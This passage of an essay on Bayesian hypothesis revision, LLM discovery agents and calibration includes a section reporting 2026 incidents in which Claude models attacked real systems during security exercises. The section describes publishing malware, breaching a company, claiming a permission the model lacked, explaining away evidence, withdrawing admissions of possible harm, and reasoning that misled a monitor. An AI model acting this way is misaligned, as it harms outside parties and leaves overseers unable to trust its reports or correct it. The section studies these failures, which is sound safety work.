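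*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) keeps the rule about ratios and describes an "open-minded" Bayesian agent that always includes a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of its named hypotheses is true. A new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all's share, and the agent then calculates the new hypothesis's posterior as if that hypothesis had been on the list from the start. In one version, the agent carries the catch-all's prior and likelihood through its equations as unknown symbols. In another, it leaves the catch-all out and makes every probability conditional on one of its named hypotheses being true. In both versions, data can support a hypothesis that nobody had thought of when the data arrived.

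### Old evidence

Whether data should be able to do this is part of the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explains the difference, physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But they were already certain of the observation $e$. If $P(e) = 1$, Bayes' rule gives $P(h \mid e) = P(h)$, so $e$ can't support any hypothesis. A common reply is to ask how probable the observation would have been to someone who didn't yet know about it.

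The alternating coin shows how much can depend on this. Suppose an agent gives 99% of its prior to its usual family of independent coins. It reserves the other 1% for dependence on the last flip, using the earlier rival with two unknown switching probabilities. After 11 flips, the rival has given the data a probability of 1/72 and the family has given them 1/5,544. The posterior odds in favour of dependence are

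$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{5{,}544}{72} \approx 0.78$$

which is a probability of about 0.44. After 20 flips, the rival's probability is about 17,600 times the family's, and the posterior probability of dependence is 0.994.

Suppose the agent doesn't think of dependence until it has seen all 20 flips. It could use those flips only to estimate the switching probabilities, and start the new hypothesis at a probability of 1% after the 20th flip. It would then need eight more alternating flips to favour dependence, and 16 in total to reach 99.4%. Or it could follow Wenmackers and Romeijn and backdate the 1% to before the first flip, which would bring it to 99.4% immediately.

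Backdating seems right in this case. The two agents have now seen the same flips and considered the same hypotheses, so it would be odd for them to disagree just because only one of them reserved 1% in advance. But an agent that chooses a prior after seeing the data can easily cheat. For any 20 flips with ten heads, however random they look, it could add the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. With a backdated prior of 1%, this hypothesis would have a posterior probability of 99.997%.

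There are about a million hypotheses of this type, one for each possible sequence, and before the flips the agent had no reason to prefer any of them. If it divides the 1% equally among them, the posterior falls to about 4%. Alternation deserves a larger share because it is easy to describe, so it could have been on a short list of patterns written in advance. By the same reasoning, an agent must count the bits needed to name a wider class. The data that suggested a hypothesis can support it, provided that its prior also reflects the other hypotheses that different data would have suggested.

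### The Model Discovery Agent

An agent also needs a source of new hypotheses, which none of these rules provides. Murphy's Model Discovery Agent uses a language model. In one set of tests, the agent has to find a formula that predicts the speed of a chemical reaction from seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. It starts with three measurements, nine textbook formulas and up to 12 suggestions from the language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It then chooses 22 more experiments, favouring those for which its current formulas predict different results.

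After each experiment, the agent checks how well its best formula fits by taking the median of the errors, each expressed as a fraction of the measured value. If the median is above a threshold, the agent shows the language model the data, the current formulas and their errors, and asks for six new formulas. Using the median prevents one odd measurement from starting a search for new formulas, but Murphy notes that it can also delay a search after a single informative failure. In the chemistry tests, the check uses errors from the previous fit, so a surprising result may affect the check one experiment late.

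Ordinary numerical code, without the language model, fits each formula to all the data and gives it a score:

$$N \ln\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{N} + C \ln N$$

Here $N$ is the number of measurements, RSS is the total squared error after scaling by the expected noise, and $C$ is the number of fitted parameters. A lower score is better, and a formula's weight is proportional to $e^{-\text{score}/2}$. The agent keeps the best 24 formulas, but only the best six once one formula fits well and has more than 90% of the weight.

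The agent needed substantially fewer experiments than the competing methods to predict new reactions accurately. In one run, it requested new formulas at steps 6 and 15 because its fits were poor, and one formula from the second batch sharply reduced its error. But it doesn't always find the right law. Murphy shows three examples after 15 measurements. The agent recovered one law almost exactly and found another with some unnecessary factors. In the third, it chose the wrong formula and had an error of 0.115, compared with 0.018 for a competing system.

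The score penalises formulas with many parameters, which helps prevent the agent from fitting noise. It doesn't penalise the agent for trying many formulas, so the more the language model proposes, the more likely one is to fit by luck. By default, every formula also has the same prior, however complicated it is.

Some versions of the agent average over a range for each parameter, and the language model may choose the range after seeing the data. Murphy warns that this can inflate the evidence for a model. In the alternating coin example, if the agent decides after 20 flips that both switching probabilities lie between 0.9 and 1, the probability of the data under the rival model rises by a factor of 45, although that model's best fit is no better than before. Murphy suggests setting the ranges in advance on physical grounds, or judging new ranges only on later data.

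Adding new formulas also doesn't correct an error that all the candidates share. Murphy tested several versions of the agent on simulated neurons that behave partly at random, giving each version the same candidate models from the language model. On one neuron, a version that allowed for randomness had a prediction error of 0.38, compared with 7.41 for one that treated the neuron as deterministic.

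### EvoBelief

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent form hypotheses freely but restricts when it may act on them. The agent plays text-based games using a language model with fixed parameters. It forms a hypothesis when an action has an unexpected result, or when it lacks a fact that would affect its next decision. Each hypothesis links a condition and an action to an expected result. The language model suggests actions and makes the default predictions, but ordinary code derives most of the hypotheses from a log of what happened.

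The agent first uses a new hypothesis only to prompt an experiment, and it decides beforehand which results would count for or against the hypothesis. To become a rule that can guide decisions, a hypothesis generally needs support from at least two different objects in at least two different episodes. The event that suggested it is never enough. Success while following a rule doesn't count as independent support for that rule. If the agent finds counterexamples, it narrows or suspends the rule, and it retires the rule if they leave it with no support.

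In a household game, the agent worked out from some bread that it could cool an object only by holding it at the open fridge, and it confirmed this with a lettuce. When it later had to cool a mug, it walked to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions. A control agent with no learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and never recovered.

Across 134 household tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, EvoBelief succeeded in 66% and the control in 43%. When both agents could also look up past events, the success rates were closer, at 69% and 57%, so the rules partly duplicate what a simple memory provides. The rules helped more in a game where the key that opened the door changed halfway through a series of 40 episodes. In one version of this game, EvoBelief solved 62% of episodes before the change and 95% after it, while the control solved none. Without experiments, EvoBelief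 did no better than the control, because its most important hypotheses never gained enough independent support.

EvoBelief also did well at finding numerical laws. In a simulated laboratory, it had to work out how a measurable property of a crystal determines the frequency at which a reactor activates. Each task was a single long episode, so the agent accepted a law after one correct prediction about a crystal it hadn't used to find the law. It completed 10 of 12 tasks at normal difficulty and 7 of 12 at a harder level, while the other agents completed none.

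So few tests are enough in worlds where the same action always has the same result. The rule about cooling needed only one success after the event that suggested it. If an action worked half the time, at random, a false rule that it always works would pass one further test half the time. Later failures would count against the rule, but the agent might already have acted on it. Wang and colleagues accept that worlds with random effects would need statistical tests instead of these fixed counts.

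### Memento 3

Memento 3, an agent built by Zhao and colleagues, relies on its whole past record. It keeps a rulebook in ordinary language and turns the rules into a program that simulates the world. It tests its plans in the program before it acts. If any observation differs from the program's prediction, the agent stops and asks a language model whether the rules are wrong or the code fails to implement them.

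A new version has to pass two checks. The language model must judge that the program follows the rulebook, and the program must reproduce every observation recorded so far. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come with no instructions, the program must predict the colour of every cell in a 64 by 64 grid after every past action. If several versions pass, the language model favours the simpler one. The agent keeps all its old versions, so it can return to a rule it dropped by mistake. In one game it went through 11 versions of the rulebook and reversed its rule about how the cursor moves.

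With Claude Opus 5, Memento 3 completed all 25 public games in 7,518 actions, 44% of the human baseline. The rulebook seems to help only modestly. In a comparison on three games, the agent completed all three without it, using 677 actions instead of 617.

A program that reproduces everything the agent has observed can still make wrong predictions. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, every wall the agent has seen is in column 7 of the grid. "A box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" then fit the record equally well, and replaying the record can't show which is right. The preference for simplicity may help, but it depends on the language model's judgement. Keeping rival models also seems to help. In one game, the agent needed 597 actions with two models, compared with 899 with one.

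Exact replay also assumes a world without noise. If the agent watched 100 flips of a fair coin, a program could pass the check only by storing the whole sequence, and it would still predict the next flip no better than chance. Zhao and colleagues had to relax the requirement for the video game Pong, where replay still had small errors in the picture and the paddles' movement. They judged the program partly by how well the agent played, and the agent won all three test games 21 to 0.

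### Waiting for fresh evidence

The Model Discovery Agent counts old evidence in full, EvoBelief never treats the event that suggested a hypothesis as enough to confirm it, and Memento 3 uses old evidence only to reject programs. Suppose a fair coin happens to alternate in its first six flips, which has a probability of 1/32, and the new hypothesis is that it always alternates. A method that counts old evidence in full would favour alternation over a fair coin by 32 to 1 if it gave both the same prior. EvoBelief's rule would wait for the pattern to appear again in another episode. Memento 3's exact replay would accept alternation until the first repeated result, and after that it would accept only programs that stored the results.

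The agent wouldn't have to wait long in this case, because five more alternating flips would be enough to reject a fair coin at the 5% level. But data can be scarce, as in another of Murphy's tests, where the agent has to predict a simulated diabetic patient's blood sugar after six trials with different meals and insulin doses. If it ignored the trials that had suggested each new model, it would have almost no data left to test that model. A reasonable compromise is to use a new hypothesis to choose safe experiments as soon as it fits the old data, but to wait for fresh evidence before taking serious risks based on it.

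The systems also differ in the kinds of hypotheses they can add. In the chemistry tests, the Model Discovery Agent searches for formulas that use seven known inputs, but its models of diabetic patients can include new hidden quantities, such as insulin that has not yet taken effect. Memento 3 can also add hidden variables, because its rules can be any program that the language model can write. EvoBelief's designers chose in advance how it represents the world. If that representation could not record whether a drawer is locked, EvoBelief could learn that pulling a particular drawer fails, but not that the drawer needs a key.

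## A 2026 case: Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the real internet. Each model therefore started with a false belief about its situation and then encountered a great deal of evidence against it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes in detail how the models handled that evidence.

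In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine. The prompts didn't state which systems were off limits. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model of about the same ability broke into a company's systems and later stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the fourth case, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lost contact with its target and tried eight times to abandon the exercise. Another misconfiguration prevented this, and the model went on to attack a third party.

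Mythos 5 had considered the true hypothesis. Early in the run, it wrote that its surroundings looked like the real internet and that publishing the software there would not be okay. It then decided that it was fairly confident of being in a simulation. Its error was to give the true hypothesis too little probability, which Bayes' rule can normally correct.

### Explaining the evidence away

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

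This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, but nobody asked Mythos 5 during the run. The copies also hadn't read the prompt that gave Mythos 5 a good reason to expect a simulation.

But enough evidence should overturn even a strong prior. If each realistic detail is 1.5 times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation, 20 independent details change the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation to about 34 to 1 against it.

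Mythos 5 avoided this conclusion by assuming that the simulation was more elaborate. When it found many real web domains, it wrote that the simulated internet was very elaborate. When security companies' scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted actors. It also treated the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged, although it really was 2026.

A perfect replica of the internet would make every observation exactly as probable as the real internet does, so no observation could count against it. The replica should pay for this with a low prior, since few designers would copy the whole internet for one exercise. An agent that retreats to a more elaborate simulation after every surprise, without becoming any less confident, is like the agent that decides after 20 flips that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. (A test martingale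 fixes its bets before each observation, so later reinterpretation can't erase the evidence.)

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after it committed to publishing the software, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when it published the software, around action 1,400, even as evidence that the internet was real accumulated.

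These answers may not have been candid. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when promised that its answer was a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise.

### A test that the model misread

Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions without systematically testing whether its environment was real. The research model ran such tests. After its target shut down, it reasoned about the question for about 50,000 tokens (word fragments). Some results were puzzling. For example, the security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

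In its reasoning, the research model counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system and 38% as signs of a simulation. A separate copy that saw the observations one at a time judged 66% of them to be signs of a real system. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake wasn't a fluke. A test is of limited use if the agent decides what the results mean after seeing them. EvoBelief's rule of deciding beforehand which results would count against a hypothesis might have helped.

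Much later, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped.

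Whether the model backed off depended heavily on whether it concluded that the environment was real. It never backed off when a fictitious company name replaced the real one. It always did when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the environment was real. The evidence alone seldom led it to that conclusion.

Having no way to give up probably made things worse. In another experiment, the instructions let the model end a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of losing its target. When Anthropic instead showed the model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it never attacked the targets it had found, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated.

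### Conclusions that didn't govern actions

Anthropic tested whether stronger evidence that the internet was real would change what Mythos 5 did. The researchers restarted the run from two points and edited the preceding output to add such evidence, for example genuine certificate details. At action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, the edits raised the share of replays in which it stated that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much as it did without the edits. At action 58, when it was only exploring, the share was between 74% and 89% regardless of the evidence.

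The 88% is how often Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility, not the probability it assigned to it. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Even that might be too high to justify continuing. If harming an outsider is 100 times as bad as solving the exercise is good, the agent should stop whenever the probability is above about 1%.

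When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. It seems to have adjusted its stated beliefs to fit its plan.

Anthropic then stated, in a single line added to the output, that the host was live on the public internet, not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never continued with its original method of publishing the software, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. This is encouraging but odd, because a simulation could print that line more easily than it could forge a certificate. An agent weighing the evidence properly would have found the certificates at least as convincing.

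Reminders of the rules worked only briefly. Anthropic inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took before the point at which it was about to do something harmful:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

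The reminder was still in the model's context, but the model's own recent actions seem to have outweighed it. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. This is also a problem for overseers who want to correct an agent during a long task.

### A real target and an imagined permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website and the name matched. In replays of key moments, it questioned this assumption only 1.5% of the time.

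Better evidence that the company was real couldn't correct this error, because a real company might or might not have agreed to take part. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system fell only from 69% to 67%. A banner on the system forbidding access reduced the share to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions only read information. A message from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

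Like Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 could state the right hypothesis but rarely did so unprompted. After the model claimed to be authorised, Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems. The model conceded every time that it had no permission.

### Anthropic's two readings

Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and said the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

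By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless. It acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. The replays also made the research model's decision to stop look much less reassuring.

The September reading is better supported, because the July one relied mainly on the models' own explanations. Those explanations can mislead automated monitors as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but it flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

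It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 in some sense knew that the internet was real. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the tool's descriptions contained signs that the environment was real. But these descriptions sometimes include fabricated content, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive by themselves.

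The other methods have limits too. The wording of a question affected the models' answers. Edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original situation, and a model restarted halfway through an attack may just continue it. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the outputs, so it is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in individual percentages. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

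Anthropic found no single cause. The models may have learned to expect simulations because many of their training environments are simulated. That expectation would usually be right in training but could be badly wrong afterwards. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks where the model has to accept failure. This version showed less biased reasoning, averaging about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

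Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate the incidents. METR doesn't appear to have published findings on them by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a separate METR review, based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August.

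### The British investigation

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project while describing that person as a simulated character.

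Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulator. They edited the summary the model received of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in three of 25.

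They also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the person was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the person's project. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the file doesn't favour either hypothesis. Other arguments were circular. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise must be solvable, so this route must be the intended one. It occasionally counted agreement between independent sources as a sign of simulation, although such agreement is evidence that the world is real.

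All the invalid arguments favoured simulation, which Järviniemi and colleagues see as a sign of motivated reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the person was real, so invalid arguments were always more likely to favour simulation. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, which is stronger evidence.

Newer models do better, at least in tests. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, although it usually stated that the outputs it saw were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered that its alignment might be under test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often, so they may have behaved well partly because they recognised the test.

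A model that calls such a test a simulation is correct, which makes its behaviour there hard to interpret. But models sometimes make the same judgement outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that this happened in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has said that nothing around it is real.

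## Calibration when no hypothesis is true

An agent that can't be sure its hypothesis space contains the truth might settle for probabilities that match observed frequencies. For example, if the agent is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance of rain. Calibration doesn't require a true model, and some methods can guarantee it on any data. But the guarantees apply to averages over many forecasts, so individual forecasts can still have large errors.

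### A calibrated forecast from a wrong model

In the alternating-coin example, the agent forecasts heads with a probability of about 1/2 on every flip. Half the flips are heads, so it is calibrated overall. But heads never comes up on the flips that follow a head, where the agent still forecasts about 1/2. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), suggests checking such flips separately when an agent has a uniform prior over biases. Checking all the flips together is a poor test of that model, because the agent passes whenever the frequency of heads converges.

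Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use the same pattern, with rain on every other day, to show that calibration is a poor measure of skill. They prefer the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, while one who sees the pattern scores 0, which is perfect. The score splits into two parts:

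$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration score} + \text{refinement score}$$

The calibration and refinement scores are computed by grouping the days by forecast. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain in its group. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather within the groups. The forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones is miscalibrated, but has a Brier score of only 0.0625.

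Miscalibration is also easier to repair. Foster and Hart prove that, whatever the weather does, a forecaster can remove the calibration part of the score in the long run by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. The forecasts of 75% and 25% would soon become 100% and 0%. The forecaster who always says 50% would gain nothing, because relabelling can't divide a single group of days.

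### Dawid's theorem

A Bayesian agent is certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. Suppose someone selects days by any rule that uses only what the agent knows when it makes each forecast. After $k$ days, let $p_k$ be the share of the selected days on which it rained, and $\pi_k$ the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that if the rule keeps selecting days forever, then

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

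with probability one according to the agent's own prior.

The proof relies on the agent expecting each forecast error to be zero on average, given the past. Dividing the error on the $n$th selected day by $n$ and adding up the results gives a sum whose variance, by the agent's reckoning, never exceeds $\frac14\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots\right)$, or about 0.41. The sum therefore converges, so the average error tends to zero. The proof also requires the agent to learn each outcome before its next forecast. Without this feedback, a Bayesian doesn't always expect to be calibrated, according to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982).

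A coherent agent, one whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, must give zero probability to being persistently miscalibrated. Suppose that each day it names a temperature that it thinks tomorrow's has a 50% chance of exceeding, and that the actual temperature was higher on 80 of the last 100 days. By its own forecasts, the chance of at least 80 was about 1 in 2 billion. Yet it still gives a probability of 50% for tomorrow, because its forecast already takes those 100 days into account. If it corrected the 50% to 80%, it would be giving the same event two probabilities on the same information.

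Dawid concluded that forecasters should trust their own probabilities as tentatively as they would trust an outside system, such as a medical diagnosis program. He thought they should modify or replace probabilities that are clearly miscalibrated, even though this is incoherent and might not improve the forecasts. Joseph Kadane replied that coherence only means internal consistency, and that someone who had decided in advance how to respond to every possible observation would have no obvious reason to change those responses later. But Kadane also thought that no human could make such a plan. An embedded agent can't make one either, so Dawid's advice seems right for it.

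### Oakes's counterexample and Belot's objection

Dawid left open whether some prior could be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. For any prior, the chance of rain could depend on the forecast. Suppose it rains with probability $x + \frac12$ after a forecast $x$ of at most 1/2, and with probability $1 - x$ after a higher forecast. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30% and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%, and no other forecast matches the frequency of rain that follows it either. By the same argument, no deterministic forecaster, Bayesian or not, can be calibrated on every sequence.

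In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), Belot (2013) argues that Bayesians are immodest. In one example, an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. If no finite amount of data would settle its opinion for good, someone could show it a repeating pattern until it thought the sequence was probably periodic, break the pattern until it changed its mind, and continue like this forever. But the agent gives this kind of failure a probability of zero.

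Yet such sequences are typical in a topological sense, which roughly means that whatever the agent has seen so far, further data could make it change its mind again. Belot shows that calibration has the same problem. On typical sequences, any Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated either on the days when it gives snow a probability of at least 50% or on the other days, even though the forecaster is certain that this won't happen.

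One reply to Belot is that topological typicality is a poor guide to what to expect. With a fair coin, the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 with probability one, but the sequences for which this happens are topologically atypical. Cisewski and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that the conditions behind Belot's criticism are self-defeating because they require extreme beliefs about such frequencies. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, respond that Belot only needs to show that agents should be allowed to doubt their long-run success, which standard Bayesianism forbids, and not that they must doubt it.

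Nielsen and Stewart would allow such doubt by dropping countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Elga (2015) had already proposed this in *Bayesian humility*. In *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision*, Weatherson (2015) instead takes Belot's argument as a reason to replace precise probabilities with imprecise ones, such as credal sets. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) keeps standard Bayesianism and asks which questions cause the trouble. For several natural classes of question, success is typical in both senses, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which a Bayesian typically fails.

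Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely disappears for a large but finite number of observations. This is the most useful reply for a real agent, which never sees an infinite sequence. Over a finite period, a coherent agent does assign some probability to being miscalibrated, like the 1 in 2 billion above. If something that improbable happens, the agent can respond as it would to a failed predictive check.

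### Calibration by randomising

Oakes's argument requires weather that depends on the current forecast. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence, even if the weather depends on all past forecasts and on the forecaster's method, as long as it doesn't depend on the current random choice. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected the result because it "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to be published.

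Hart's short proof treats forecasting as a game against the weather:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the weather's strategy, and so the true chance of rain each day. It could announce that chance, rounded to the nearest of $N$ evenly spaced values. Rounding would add an error of at most $1/(2N)$, and over $T$ days chance variation would add at most $\frac12\sqrt{N/T}$ on average.
2. With $T = N^3$ days, the two errors add up to at most $1/N$. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the weather might use.
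3. In a finite game with random strategies, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that one strategy is then good enough against all of them. The forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the weather.

An average error of 0.1 therefore takes 1,000 forecasts, and an error of 0.01 takes a million. The proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists, but others have since found explicit ones. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) improved the guarantee slightly, so that the total error over $T$ forecasts grows at most in proportion to $T^{0.663}$ instead of $T^{0.667}$. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the guaranteed average error over a million forecasts from 0.01 to about 0.0095.

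The guarantee allows serious errors. Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts. In 100 of them it gives an event a 1% chance, and the event happens every time. If the other 900 are perfectly calibrated, its average calibration error is still only 0.099. An agent about to take a dangerous action needs to know whether its current forecast is one of those 100. *The calibration question* (Lad, 1984) goes further and argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any single event.

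The guarantee also fails if the world reacts to the forecast before the outcome occurs. An agent that acts on a forecast may reveal it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a construction team sees the map before building the road. Deterministic forecasters can still meet a weaker standard, which Foster and Hart call continuous calibration. It uses gradual boundaries between groups of forecasts, so 49.9% and 50.1% aren't treated as unrelated.

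### Calibration on many subsequences

Always forecasting 50% satisfies Foster and Vohra's standard on the alternating coin. Multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018, is stricter and requires calibration within many overlapping groups of cases at once. In the form that *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) uses, each group has a function $g$ that equals 1 for cases in the group and 0 for the rest. If $p_t$ is the forecast and $y_t$ the outcome, the error for a group is

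$$\sum_v \left|\sum_{t:\,p_t = v} g_t\,(p_t - y_t)\right|$$

where $v$ runs over the forecasts used. The multicalibration error is the largest such error for any group.

If 1,000 coin flips alternate between heads and tails, and one group contains the flips that follow a head, an agent that always forecasts 50% is wrong by 1/2 on each of the roughly 500 flips in that group. These errors are all in the same direction, so they add up to about 250. To reduce this total, the agent has to forecast heads with a probability near zero after a head. It can learn to do this without any hypothesis about alternation, but only if someone has included the group. Choosing the groups therefore raises the same problem as choosing a statistic for a predictive check.

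With a few groups that depend only on circumstances, the agent can run a separate calibrated forecaster for every combination of groups. With 20 groups there could be a million combinations, but better methods exist. Their total error over $T$ forecasts grows roughly as

$$T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log |G|}$$

where $|G|$ is the number of groups, so adding more groups costs little.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that the exponent 2/3 is the best possible in general. The proof needs only three groups, one each for forecasts well above the true chance, well below it and close to it. Under plain calibration, a forecaster can do better by misstating some forecasts so that new errors cancel old ones, but errors in different groups can't cancel under multicalibration. Multicalibration also needs more data when an agent learns from a fixed data set. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*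 (2026) finds that an error of $\varepsilon$ requires roughly $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for plain calibration. For an error of 0.01, that is about a million instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The guarantee is weakest for rare groups because it limits the total error. If the limit over a million forecasts is 10,000, every forecast for a group with only 50 members could be wrong. When the agent first meets a group, it has no past errors to correct.

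These methods can work alongside an existing model. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx et al., 2025) gives a way to recalibrate forecasts of any bounded outcome, including numerical ones, without making them less accurate. In the paper's tests, this improved decisions about energy systems.

### Intervals that widen after misses

An agent that predicts a number can give an interval instead of a probability. Conformal prediction makes a 90% interval just wide enough to have covered about 90% of past prediction errors. (Conformal test martingales use the same comparison with past errors to raise alarms.) As Prinster and colleagues explain, the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. This rate is an average over all cases, so it may be much lower for unusual ones.

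Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2021 that doesn't need exchangeability. The agent adjusts the miss rate it aims for, $\alpha_t$, after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the desired miss rate, $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, each miss lowers the next target by 0.045, which widens the interval, and each success raises the target by 0.005.

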